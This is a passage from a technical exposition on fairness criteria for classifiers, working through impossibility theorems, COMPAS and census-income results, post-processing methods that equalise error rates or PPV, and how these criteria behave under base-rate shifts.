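Under equalised odds the last fraction is the same in both groups, so a difference in base rates produces a difference in PPV. The only useful exception is a classifier with an FPR of zero, which selects no negatives and so has a PPV of 100 per cent in every group. (A classifier that selects only negatives would also have equal PPVs, of zero.) *Fair prediction with disparate impact* uses a rearranged version of this equation to explain why equal PPVs require unequal error rates in COMPAS, where the base rates are 51 and 39 per cent.

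Better prediction eases the conflict over PPV but worsens the one over selection rates. If the lender could achieve a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.9 in both groups, the gap in PPV would shrink from 33 percentage points to 21, but the gap in selection rates would double from 12 points to 24.

### Equal selection rates and equal PPV

Yes-or-no decisions can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity, even when base rates differ. Suppose the lender selects 40 people from each group, and 24 of each 40 are positives. Both groups then have a selection rate of 20 per cent and a PPV of 60 per cent. But the TPR is 24 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so equalised odds fails badly.

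The lender's refusals are less reliable for group A than for group B. Each group has 160 refused applicants, of whom 76 in A and 16 in B are positives, so a refusal is wrong 48 per cent of the time in A and 10 per cent in B. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) distinguishes predictive parity, which covers only positive predictions, from sufficiency, which requires every prediction to be equally reliable across groups.

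Sufficiency and demographic parity can't both hold when base rates differ. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, write the base rate as an average over the two kinds of decision:

π = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × (share of positives among people refused).

If all the quantities on the right are equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too. When base rates differ, even perfect prediction does not remove the conflict, because it violates demographic parity.

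These conflicts are older than the argument about COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces them to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It also proves that if features are distributed differently in two groups, a classifier can pass any finite list of criteria that compare group averages and still fail another criterion of the same kind, even when base rates are equal. The criterion it fails may be a mathematical function that matches no complaint anyone would make, so this result is a weaker objection to a fairness test than the conflicts above.

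### Adding a coin

Randomising decisions doesn't remove the conflict, because the TPR and FPR of a random rule are averages over people and coin tosses, and the two identities hold for averages. Canetti and colleagues give a more intuitive reason. Among people with the same score in the same group, the coin toss is independent of the true outcome, so it can't help separate positives from negatives.

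Calculations from ProPublica's counts suggest that a court could equalise both COMPAS error rates between black and white defendants by changing some ratings at random. It would lower 15 per cent of black defendants' higher-risk ratings to low and raise 19 per cent of white defendants' low ratings to higher risk. To equalise FPR alone, it could lower a random 48 per cent of black defendants' higher-risk ratings and leave white defendants' ratings unchanged. Each cell below gives the figure for black defendants first.

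| Black / white | As rated | Equal TPR and FPR | Equal FPR only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 45% / 23% | 38% / 38% | 23% / 23% |
| TPR | 72% / 52% | 62% / 62% | 38% / 52% |
| Selection rate | 59% / 35% | 50% / 47% | 31% / 35% |
| PPV | 63% / 59% | 63% / 51% | 63% / 59% |
| New arrests among people rated low | 35% / 29% | 40% / 29% | 46% / 29% |

Equalising both error rates widens the gap in PPV from 4 points to 12. The selection rates come close together because COMPAS doesn't separate the two outcomes very well, so TPR − FPR is small.

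The last column weakens one defence of COMPAS. When base rates differ, keeping PPV equal across groups makes some difference in error rates unavoidable, but it doesn't determine which group has the higher FPR. A court could have lowered the FPR for black defendants to the level for white defendants without changing PPV. It would then have missed many more new arrests among black defendants, and a low rating would have been much less reliable for them.

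### The same conflict for scores

A judge who uses COMPAS sees a score and may never apply a cut-off. The usual requirement for scores is calibration within groups, which means that of the people in each group with a score of 0.6, for example, 60 per cent turn out to be positives. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a calibrated score can have the same average for positives in both groups, and the same average for negatives in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

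The proof is short. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate. If y is the average score of positives and x is the average score of negatives, then π = π·y + (1 − π)·x, which rearranges to

(1 − π)·x = π·(1 − y).

Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives, each the same in both groups. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate. This gives x = 1 − y for group A, whose base rate is 50 per cent, and x = (1 − y)/4 for group B, whose base rate is 20 per cent. Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues covers rules that randomly treat identical people differently, as well as scores that people assign by judgement. They also show that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction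 or nearly equal base rates.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Even when a score is calibrated for two groups, one group may have a larger share of very high scores among its members above the threshold, which gives it a higher positive predictive value (PPV). COMPAS comes close to satisfying both criteria.

### Keeping the scores calibrated

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines a compromise that keeps calibration but equalises only one error measure across groups. This can be the average score of negatives, for example, or a weighted sum of that and the corresponding measure for positives. Calibration is sometimes compatible with one such condition, but adding a second, different one again requires perfect prediction.

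Pleiss and colleagues' method makes the scores less informative for the group with the lower error. Suppose negatives in A have an average score of 0.16 and negatives in B have an average of 0.08. For two-thirds of B's members, picked at random, the method replaces the score with B's base rate of 0.20. The scores stay calibrated, because 20 per cent of the people picked are positives, and the average for B's negatives rises to 0.16. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error, as long as the original scores can't be improved. They still found the method unsatisfactory, because it helps nobody in A and withholds information about randomly chosen people in B.

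Sometimes even this is impossible. If negatives in A had an average score of 0.30, withholding could not raise the average for B's negatives above 0.20. This happened with COMPAS, where matching the false positive measure for black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than giving them all their group's base rate. On income data, the method equalised the false negative measure between men and women but widened the gap in false positives. It did little harm only on a set of heart patients, because the two age groups were already almost level. Pleiss and colleagues advise practitioners to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

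### Equalising PPV by post-processing

An institution that wants only predictive parity can't always get it from calibrated scores either. In an example they concede is somewhat contrived, Canetti and colleagues construct a score that gives every member of a group that group's base rate. The score is calibrated, but however the lender selects people, even at random, PPV is 50 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. If both groups' scores take the same set of values, separate thresholds can give the groups the same PPV, at any level between the higher base rate and the top score.

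Thresholds that equalise PPV across groups may look unjust. In a group where high scores are more common, people above any threshold tend to be more likely to repay, so PPV is higher. To bring it down to the other group's level, the lender has to lower the threshold for the group with the better scores. Even when the groups have the same base rate, thresholds can't always make both approvals and refusals equally reliable across groups.

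Canetti and colleagues partly avoid the conflict by letting the classifier defer some decisions. It passes some people to another decision-maker, with a probability that depends on their score and group, until the people left in each group have the same distribution of scores. On the COMPAS data, this equalised TPR, FPR, PPV and the reliability of low-risk predictions among the defendants who got a prediction. It works because the remaining defendants have equal base rates across groups. The conflict returns once the deferred cases are counted. Even if the second decision-maker never erred, the whole process would not equalise all four measures, though Canetti and colleagues think it might then count as procedurally fair.

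### Where the base rates come from

All these results take the base rates as given, and those in the COMPAS data are doubtful. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had inflated the share of defendants with a new arrest within two years from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error barely changed FPR and TPR but lowered PPV. If the overall FPR and TPR stay as ProPublica reported them, PPV for all defendants falls from 61 to about 52 per cent.

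A new arrest is also an imperfect sign of a new crime. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group after a crime, that group will look more criminal in the records than it is. Part of the 12-point difference between black and white defendants could come from policing. If the true reoffending rates were equal, the three criteria would not conflict when measured against actual reoffending, but nobody could confirm this from arrest records.

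Base rates can also change in response to the decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing how a classifier will judge them. Compliance is the positive outcome, and it raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR. If that decision is worth r, a person complies when the cost of complying is at most r × (TPR − FPR). The institution first equalises the error rates by randomising, as Hardt and colleagues do. It then sets r separately for each group so that the same share of each complies. Base rates and error rates are then equal across groups, so all three criteria hold.

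In one example, compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the average is 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without any incentive, only people with negative costs comply, which is 50 per cent of X and 16 per cent of Y. If both groups are at (0.3, 0.7), raising the stakes for Y to 2.5 while leaving them at zero for X brings both to 50 per cent. The rates also match if the stakes for X are higher, as long as those for Y exceed them by 2.5.

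The same favourable decision is then worth more to a member of Y than to a member of X. This inequality is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution. In other cases, equal stakes can equalise compliance. If X's costs had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, stakes of 5 for everybody would bring compliance to 84 per cent in both groups. With other cost distributions, the only equal stakes that equalise compliance also penalise it and reduce it in both groups.

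This result is consistent with the earlier theorems because it uses their exception for equal base rates. It proves mathematically that suitable stakes exist, but it has no data on whether people respond as the model assumes. People must know how the classifier treats them and be able to change the outcome it predicts. The institution must know how costs are distributed in each group and be free to vary the consequences. The model suits tax compliance or benefit rules better than a medical diagnosis or a past conviction, which no incentive can change. A new arrest depends partly on future choices, so the model could apply to COMPAS in principle, but a court might then have to attach different penalties to the same rating for black and white defendants.

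## Income and reoffending data: meeting the criteria approximately

When base rates differ, no useful classifier can satisfy all of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity exactly. But a lender or a court may accept nearly equal rates, and a regulator may allow a small gap. Each criterion then holds if no two groups' rates differ by more than a tolerance, δ. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, by Jiang and Dobriban, describes a way to find the most accurate classifier that meets several criteria within such tolerances. On COMPAS and US income data, this method closed most of the gaps but reduced accuracy considerably.

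### How much room a tolerance leaves

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that a small tolerance removes much of the conflict. Their simplest case equalises FPR, the share of positives that the classifier misses (1 − TPR), and accuracy. If two groups have the same error rates, their accuracies differ by

(difference in base rates) × (FPR − share of positives missed).

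With no tolerance, the false positive and false negative rates must be equal. With a tolerance of δ on each measure, they can differ by up to 2δ divided by the difference in base rates. In ProPublica's COMPAS counts, the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.05 lets the two error rates differ by up to 83 percentage points. About 97 per cent of all possible pairs of error rates fall within that limit.

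PPV has no such simple formula. Bell and colleagues rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and used a computer to count the arithmetically possible combinations of FPR, TPR and PPV. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.05, there were many combinations wherever the two base rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, especially if both were near 50 per cent.

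The 97 per cent includes useless combinations, such as a classifier that selects 90 per cent of negatives and misses 90 per cent of positives. Bell and colleagues therefore also studied real people in five data sets on school exams, student grades, loans, diabetes and US census answers. They fixed the number of people to select and the PPV, usually at 70 per cent, then searched for a set of people whose selection would give every group similar error rates and a similar PPV. In 29 of 32 cases, such a set existed for at least some numbers of people selected. In the diabetes data, where the base rate was 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, it existed only if the classifier selected between 5 and 10 per cent of patients.

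The search used people's true outcomes, which a real classifier doesn't know. Jiang and Dobriban object that it assumes a classifier that can label the test cases in any way, and that it depends on features of the population that usually can't be controlled. Bell and colleagues themselves leave open how to find a suitable classifier.

### Searching over operating points

Jiang and Dobriban start from an existing score and consider only what it can achieve. The unknowns are the groups' operating points, each consisting of an FPR and a TPR, so with two groups there are four numbers to find.

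Each point must lie in its group's ROC hull, so the method represents it as a weighted average of the hull's corners, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

All the groups' rates are within a tolerance δ of each other if some central value is within δ/2 of each of them. The selection rate is a weighted sum of TPR and FPR, so a tolerance on any of these three rates is a linear condition. PPV is harder because it is a fraction with unknowns in both the numerator and the denominator. The method fixes the central PPV in advance, which makes its tolerance linear too.

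On the ROC graph, all operating points with the same PPV lie on one straight line through (0, 0). For a PPV of v, the slope of that line is

v / (1 − v) × (1 − π) / π.

A PPV tolerance therefore confines each group to a wedge between two such lines. If the lender wants a PPV between 0.575 and 0.625 in both of the earlier groups, A and B, whose base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, A's TPR must be 1.35 to 1.67 times its FPR, and B's must be 5.4 to 6.7 times. These wedges are close together only near (0, 0). If the groups' TPRs and FPRs must also be within 0.05 of each other, B's FPR can be at most 0.04 and its TPR at most 0.19. A higher target PPV would allow a higher TPR, but only a very good score could achieve both.

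Once the central PPV is fixed, the conditions and the expected cost of errors are all linear, so a linear program can find the operating points that minimise this cost. The method repeats this for 1,000 evenly spaced values of the central PPV and keeps the best result. Jiang and Dobriban prove that a search over every possible value would find the optimum, so any shortfall comes only from the gaps between the values tried. If no value allows all the conditions to be met, the method loosens all the tolerances by the smallest common factor that does.

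Finally, the lender needs a rule that puts each group at its chosen point. If the point is on the upper edge of the hull, mixing two neighbouring thresholds is enough. If it is inside the hull, the method also mixes in a random guess. With probability λ it ignores a person's score and selects them with probability r, which gives

new TPR = (1 − λ)·TPR + λ·r

new FPR = (1 − λ)·FPR + λ·r.

Replacing some decisions with random guesses moves the group from the edge of the hull towards the diagonal. To bring group A from its middle threshold to (0.3, 0.7), as in the earlier example, λ must be 0.2 and r must be 0.3. Many starting points on the edge lead to the same target, and the method picks the one that changes the fewest decisions. Anybody's decision can be replaced by a guess, though Jiang and Dobriban suggest that later work could restrict the guessing to part of the population.

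### Results on two data sets

The COMPAS sample has 5,278 black and white defendants. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built the income data set, ACSIncome, from a yearly US Census Bureau survey. The data set covers 1,664,500 working people in 2018, and the positive outcome is an income above $50,000. Jiang and Dobriban compared five racial groups and, in a separate test, men and women.

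Each data set was split at random 50 times. In each split, 30 per cent of the records were used to train a small neural network, 35 per cent to calculate the adjustment and 35 per cent to test it. The tolerance was 0.05 for selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV. The gaps below, given before and after the adjustment, are the largest differences between any two groups, averaged over the 50 splits.

| | COMPAS, race | ACSIncome, race | ACSIncome, sex |
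|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Selection rate gap | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.05 |
| TPR gap | 0.27 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0.14 → 0.05 |
| FPR gap | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.08 → 0.02 |
| PPV gap | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

A better search could not have preserved much more accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban also calculated the best accuracy possible with the same scores if the test outcomes were known in advance, which was 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.69 for the five racial groups.

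They report that their method met all four criteria, but two of the PPV gaps in the table are above the 0.05 tolerance. They count a criterion as met if the average gap is within two standard deviations of the tolerance, using the standard deviation of the gap across splits. On COMPAS the PPV gap had a standard deviation of 0.04, so an average gap of 0.13 would also have passed. The original model also passed the PPV test, with the same average gap and standard deviation. This rule makes it easier for a method to pass if its results vary more between splits, and a court that adopts one classifier gets the gap from one split, not the average.

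The gaps were at or below 0.05 in the records used to work out the adjustment, so the excess appeared when the rule was applied to new people. It did not appear between men and women, both large groups. With five racial groups, the smallest probably has too few selected people to estimate PPV precisely.

### How many decisions changed

Jiang and Dobriban report "interventions" in 6 per cent of decisions on COMPAS and 3 per cent for the five racial groups, and describe this as few changes to the original classifier's predictions. But their appendix counts interventions as changes from the threshold mixture used before random guessing, which is already adjusted to suit the fairness criteria. A group whose target is on the edge of its hull therefore contributes no interventions, however far its threshold has moved.

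The accuracy figures show that more decisions changed than the intervention rates indicate. Accuracy can fall by ten points only if at least 10 per cent of decisions change, so the 3 per cent for the racial groups can't be the full number. On COMPAS, at least 7 per cent must have changed. Jiang and Dobriban also tested an older method by Celis and colleagues. Its intervention rate on COMPAS was zero, even though its accuracy was 18 points below the original model's.

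Comparing the method's decisions with the original model's shows how many people would get a different decision. The published count measures only how much randomness the method adds after it has reset the thresholds.

### What is left of the accuracy

On the income data, the adjusted classifier's accuracy of 0.69 is only 6 percentage points above that of a rule that predicts nobody earns more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues calculated that this rule is right 63.1 per cent of the time. The original model beat it by 16 points. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, about 53 per cent of the black and white defendants had no new arrest, so rating everybody low risk would be right for that share of them. The neural network beat this baseline by roughly 15 points before the adjustment and 8 points after it.

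Most of the loss in accuracy comes from requiring predictive parity. Jiang and Dobriban also ran a method by Xian and Zhao that aimed only at demographic parity. On COMPAS, its accuracy was 0.67 and its gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR were at most 0.06, but its PPV gap was 0.15. For the five racial groups, its accuracy was 0.78 and its PPV gap was 0.35. In these data, an institution that accepts unequal PPV therefore loses about one point of accuracy, compared with seven or ten for one that requires all four criteria.

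A fixed tolerance is also easier to meet when the classifier selects few people. Suppose a court kept a random one in five of COMPAS's higher-risk ratings and changed the others to low. Calculated from ProPublica's counts, the effect would be:

| | As rated | One in five kept |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate gap | 24 points | 5 points |
| TPR gap | 20 points | 4 points |
| FPR gap | 21 points | 4 points |
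| PPV gap | 4 points | 4 points |
| Accuracy | 65% | 56% |

All four gaps are now within 0.05 (the selection rate gap is 0.048 before rounding). The court has achieved this by throwing away most of the information in the ratings, and black defendants who are not arrested again are still almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Jiang and Dobriban's method keeps about half of the model's advantage over rating everybody low risk, while the court keeps only a fifth. But the example shows that meeting four criteria within 0.05 is not enough to judge a method by, without also knowing its accuracy and selection rate.

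A limit on the ratio of the two FPRs would detect the court's trick, because the ratio doesn't change when both shrink by the same factor. Bell and colleagues used ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 in their tests on real data for a similar reason. If the FPRs may differ by up to 0.05, then 0.002 and 0.04 count as equal, although one is twenty times the other.

### Fifty score bins

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) reports a much smaller loss of performance. Its method adjusts scores instead of decisions. It sorts people into bins by score, 50 in most of the tests, and gives each group its own table of probabilities for moving a person from one bin to another. It looks for the tables that move people the least while keeping four measures nearly equal across groups in every bin: the share of the group's members who are in the bin, the share of its positives,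 the share of its negatives, and the proportion of positives among its members there. Further conditions limit how far people can move and ensure that higher bins still contain a larger proportion of positives.

The proportion of positives in a bin has unknowns in both its numerator and denominator, the same obstacle that PPV presents to Jiang and Dobriban. Hsu and colleagues leave the proportion free and approximate the quantities that cause the difficulty with strings of binary digits. This turns the task into an integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Software for such programs also reports a limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. After ten minutes, this limit was 17 per cent on average for COMPAS and between 2 and 11 per cent for six prediction tasks from census data.

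On the census tasks, all three kinds of gap shrank on average. The chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, a common measure of ranking accuracy, fell by less than 0.001. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the trade-offs between fairness criteria can be negligible in practice.

Their definition of a gap explains much of this. With 50 bins, each holds about 2 per cent of people, so the share of a group's members in any one bin can't differ much between groups. But small differences can add up. If each of the top 25 bins holds one percentage point more of group A's members than of group B's, the largest gap in any bin may be only 0.01, but a threshold at the middle selects 25 points more of A than of B. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition avoids the strict trade-offs in the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. After the adjustment,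 the proportion of positives, which doesn't shrink with the size of the bin, still differed between groups by 12 to 21 points in the worst bin.

Jiang and Dobriban object that the method fixes each group's threshold at its median score when it has to produce yes-or-no decisions, and that randomly changing decisions from there may not reach the best operating point. In their COMPAS test, the method had an accuracy of 0.63 and left gaps of 0.26 in selection rates and 0.25 in TPR. The objection is sound for the two-bin version they tested. With 50 bins, the method can treat people differently across the whole range of scores, so the test is weak evidence about the version that Hsu and colleagues recommend.

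### People the classifier refuses

None of the four criteria in Jiang and Dobriban's main test measures how reliable a refusal is. The usual measure is the false omission rate, the share of positives among the people the classifier refuses. The adjustment widened the gap in this rate from 0.03 to 0.15 on COMPAS, from 0.08 to 0.23 between racial groups in the income data, and from 0.06 to 0.14 between men and women.

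As in the earlier example with equal selection rates and equal PPV, all of the difference in base rates has to show up among the people refused:

difference in false omission rates = difference in base rates / (1 − selection rate).

The gap between the groups among those refused is then even larger than the gap in their base rates. For COMPAS, a low rating would therefore become a less reliable sign that black defendants, whose base rate is higher, will not reoffend.

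Jiang and Dobriban tried adding false omission parity as a further criterion. At a tolerance of 0.05 they often found no solution, so they raised the tolerance to 0.10 and dropped demographic parity and the condition on FPR. That left equal opportunity, predictive parity and false omission parity. Between men and women in the income data, accuracy did not fall, and on COMPAS it fell only from 0.68 to 0.65. With five racial groups, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and two-thirds of the runs still needed slightly looser tolerances.

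In that last case, leaving out the condition on FPR increased the FPR gap from 0.09 to 0.57. People with low incomes in one racial group were then 57 percentage points more likely than those in another to be classified as high earners. Groups A and B show how this can happen. The lender must select 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B for both groups to have a PPV of 60 per cent and a false omission rate of 10 per cent. Its FPR is then 64 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B.

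The classifier for the five racial groups has an accuracy of 0.57, which is also lower than the accuracy of predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. That rule selects nobody, so it has no gap between groups in selection rate, TPR or FPR.

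## Simulated base-rate shifts: what carries over and what drifts

Jiang and Dobriban tested each adjusted classifier on people from the same data set they had used to adjust it, so the base rates barely differed. A lender applies its rule to later applicants, whose base rates may be quite different. Asiaee and Aryan worked out that if base rates change in one particular way, equalised odds carries over exactly, but demographic parity and predictive parity usually don't.

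### The assumption

Write X for a person's features, Y for the outcome (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and A for the group. A group-wise base-rate shift from an old population to a new one satisfies

P_new(X | Y, A) = P_old(X | Y, A),

while P(Y = 1 | A), the group's base rate π, can take any new value. This is the condition that the hospital's patients had to meet. For loans, it means that this year's blue repayers have the same mix of incomes, job histories and debts as last year's, and so on for the other three combinations of group and outcome. The base rate can rise in one group and fall in another, and the sizes of the groups can change too.

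In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already studied both this kind of shift and covariate shift, in which P(Y | X, A) stays fixed instead. Under covariate shift, an applicant with given features is as likely to repay as before, but the mix of applicants changes. If more blue applicants have steady jobs, for example, the blue base rate rises. Blue defaulters are then also more likely than before to have steady jobs, so the model may approve a larger share of them. Either kind of shift can raise a base rate, so a lender can't tell from the rise alone which one has happened.

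Chen and colleagues looked for worst-case limits on how unfair a classifier could become after a shift of a given size. Asiaee and Aryan considered only the narrower change, which gave them exact answers.

### Why the error rates stay the same

Let h(x, a) be the chance that the lender's rule selects a person from group a with features x. With a single threshold, this chance is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. With a randomised threshold, it is p for people who score between the two thresholds. Group a's TPR is the average of this chance over its positives:

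TPR = Σ h(x, a) × P(X = x | Y = 1, A = a),

where the sum runs over all possible features. The first factor depends only on the rule, which the lender has not changed. The second is the same in both populations by assumption. TPR therefore stays the same, and so does FPR, which is the same sum with Y = 0. Neither sum contains π.

Asiaee and Aryan state their theorem only for fixed thresholds, but the argument holds for any h between 0 and 1, as long as people with the same features and group have the same chance of selection whether or not they would repay. The method of Hardt and colleagues meets this condition because the lender tosses the coin without knowing whether the applicant would repay.

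The same holds at every threshold, so each group's ROC curve and ROC hull don't change. Groups that shared an operating point still share it, and any differences in error rates between groups stay the same, so this kind of shift can neither create nor remove a violation of equalised odds.

The result applies only if the lender keeps its rule unchanged, and many lenders would update their scores. Under the assumption, the correct update multiplies a person's odds of a positive outcome by the same factor as the group's base-rate odds. If a group's base rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent, its odds rise from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 2.67, so someone who had a 50 per cent chance of repaying now has a 73 per cent chance. The imaginary bank that lends only above 70 per cent would now approve this person, and the group's TPR and FPR would both rise. Updating the scores correctly while keeping the same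 cut-off can therefore break equalised odds.

### How selection rates and PPV move

The two identities imply that, when TPR and FPR are fixed, a group's selection rate changes by (TPR − FPR) times the change in its base rate, and the odds PPV/(1 − PPV) change by the same factor as the odds for the base rate.

In the earlier example, groups A and B were both at the operating point (0.3, 0.7). Suppose B's base rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent and A's stays at 50.

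| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Positives selected | 70 of 100 | 28 of 40 | 56 of 80 |
| Negatives selected | 30 of 100 | 48 of 160 | 36 of 120 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 46% |
| PPV | 70% | 37% | 61% |
| Positives among people refused | 30% | 10% | 22% |

B's selection rate rises by 8 points and its PPV by 24, while its error rates stay the same. The gaps between the groups shrink, from 12 points to 4 for selection rates and from 33 to 9 for PPV, because the base rates are closer together. If B's base rate had instead fallen to 10 per cent, the gaps would have grown to 16 and 49 points. An auditor who measured only selection rates might praise the lender in the first case and blame it in the second, although it used the same rule in both.

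The effect on PPV depends on where the base rate starts. At this operating point, a rise in the base rate from 0 to 10 per cent adds 21 points to PPV, but a rise from 90 to 100 per cent adds only 5. Asiaee and Aryan warn that PPV can change sharply when base rates move towards extreme values, which is true here for rare outcomes but not for very common ones.

### When the other criteria survive

Suppose a classifier satisfies demographic parity before the shift. It still does afterwards only if both selection rates move by the same amount, which means

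(change in A's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in B).

Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that is informative in both groups can't satisfy demographic parity before and after a shift unless the changes happen to fit this equation. (A looser remark in their paper suggests that it is enough for both base rates to change in the same proportion, but this does not follow from the theorem.)

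The condition can be very hard to meet. The earlier lender selected 40 of the 200 people in each group, and 24 of those 40 were positives, so it satisfied both demographic parity and predictive parity. Its TPR − FPR was 0.08 in A and 0.50 in B. If B's base rate rose by 5 points, A's would have to rise by 31 points to keep the selection rates equal. If both base rates rose by a fifth, to 60 per cent in A and 24 per cent in B, the selection rates would be 20.8 per cent in A and 22 per cent in B.

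For any classifier, equal PPVs stay equal if the base-rate odds of both groups change by the same factor. This lender had a PPV of 60 per cent in each group. If B's base rate rose to 40 per cent, its PPV would rise to 80 per cent, and A's base rate would have to reach 73 per cent for A's PPV to match.

### A classifier tuned to every criterion

The same calculation applies to the mixtures that Jiang and Dobriban tuned to keep four rates nearly equal. Suppose their method puts group A at (0.08, 0.13) and group B at (0.03, 0.17). With the original base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, all four gaps are within 5 points. The table shows the gaps if B's base rate changes but the lender keeps the same rule.

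| Group B's base rate | 10% | 20% (when tuned) | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| FPR gap | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Selection rate gap | 6 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| PPV gap | 23 points | 3 points | 17 points |

Only the gaps in TPR and FPR are guaranteed to stay within the tolerance. Predictive parity fails whichever way the base rate moves, and demographic parity fails if the rate falls to 10 per cent. To restore them, the lender would have to repeat the search with the new base rates, and it might find no useful solution.

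Even a lender that wants only equalised odds has a reason to look at its rule again, because the common operating point may no longer be the cheapest. Provost and Fawcett show that two operating points have the same expected cost if the line between them has the slope

(cost of a false positive × (1 − π)) / (cost of a missed positive × π),

where π is the base rate among all applicants. When π rises, the slope falls, which favours points further up and to the right. (The formula that Hardt and colleagues print for choosing the common point leaves out the base rates, so it is easy to miss this.)

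Suppose both groups could also reach (0.5, 0.85), and a missed positive costs twice as much as a false positive. With the original 140 positives and 260 negatives, the total cost is 162 units at (0.3, 0.7) and 172 at (0.5, 0.85). After B's base rate doubles, there are 180 positives and 220 negatives, and the costs become 174 at (0.3, 0.7) and 164 at (0.5, 0.85). The lender can move both groups to (0.5, 0.85) and still satisfy equalised odds. It can work out the new thresholds and coin weights from its old records because the ROC curves have not changed.

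### Experiments with artificial shifts

Asiaee and Aryan tested these results on simulated people with two features, drawn from bell curves with separate centres for each combination of group and outcome. They trained classifiers with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 for the two groups, then tested them with pairs ranging from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalised-odds gap, defined as the TPR gap plus the FPR gap, stayed near 0.03 throughout. The gap in selection rates ranged from almost zero, where the base rates matched, to more than 0.2. The selection-rate gap changed linearly and the PPV gap followed a curve, both close to the values calculated from the formulas.

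Every test population came from the same bell curves as the training data, so the assumption held exactly. The close match confirms the algebra but is not evidence that real populations change this way.

The same is true of their test on Adult, an older census data set of about 48,000 people in which the task is to predict income. They resampled high and low earners separately within each sex to get the base rates they wanted. They also list COMPAS and a survey of medical spending among their data sets, but give no results for either. All their classifiers used fixed thresholds, so only the proof covers randomised ones.

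### Re-tuning without knowing outcomes

An institution that has to satisfy demographic parity may need to re-tune its thresholds after a shift, often before it knows any of the new outcomes. The method of Asiaee and Aryan starts by estimating each group's new base rate from features alone. The simplest way to do this, which Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, describe, is to solve the selection-rate identity for π:

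π = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the lender in the example sees B's selection rate rise to 46 per cent, it can calculate a base rate of (0.46 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 40 per cent. With these error rates, a one-point mistake in the selection rate puts the base rate off by 2.5 points. If TPR − FPR were only 0.08, the base rate would be off by 12.5 points. The calculation assumes that TPR and FPR haven't changed, so it can't test whether they have.

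The method then corrects everyone's score for the new base rate and tries a range of selection rates. For each rate, it finds the threshold each group needs to reach that rate. It keeps the rate with the fewest expected errors, which it can calculate from the old TPR and FPR and the estimated base rates.

In the main simulation, the two groups' base rates went from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. The results after the shift were:

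| | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | Equalised-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Re-tuned, scores not corrected | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| Re-tuned, scores corrected | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

Re-tuning closed about four-fifths of the gap in selection rates, but the equalised-odds gap became five times as large and the PPV gap also grew. Because the criteria conflict, an institution that re-tunes its thresholds to restore demographic parity after base rates shift gives up the equal error rates it would have kept if it had left the thresholds unchanged.

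Asiaee and Aryan call the old rule's gap of 0.106 a substantial violation, but the shift may not have caused it. The shift swapped the two groups' base rates, so a classifier with nearly equal error rates would have had a gap of roughly similar size beforehand, in favour of the other group.

Correcting the scores made almost no difference to the gap. The correction doesn't change the order of people within a group, so a threshold that selects 30 per cent of a group picks the same people either way. A lender can also count its own approvals without knowing who will repay. The estimated base rates matter more for deciding which common selection rate would produce the fewest mistakes. In the simulation, about 500 people per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05.

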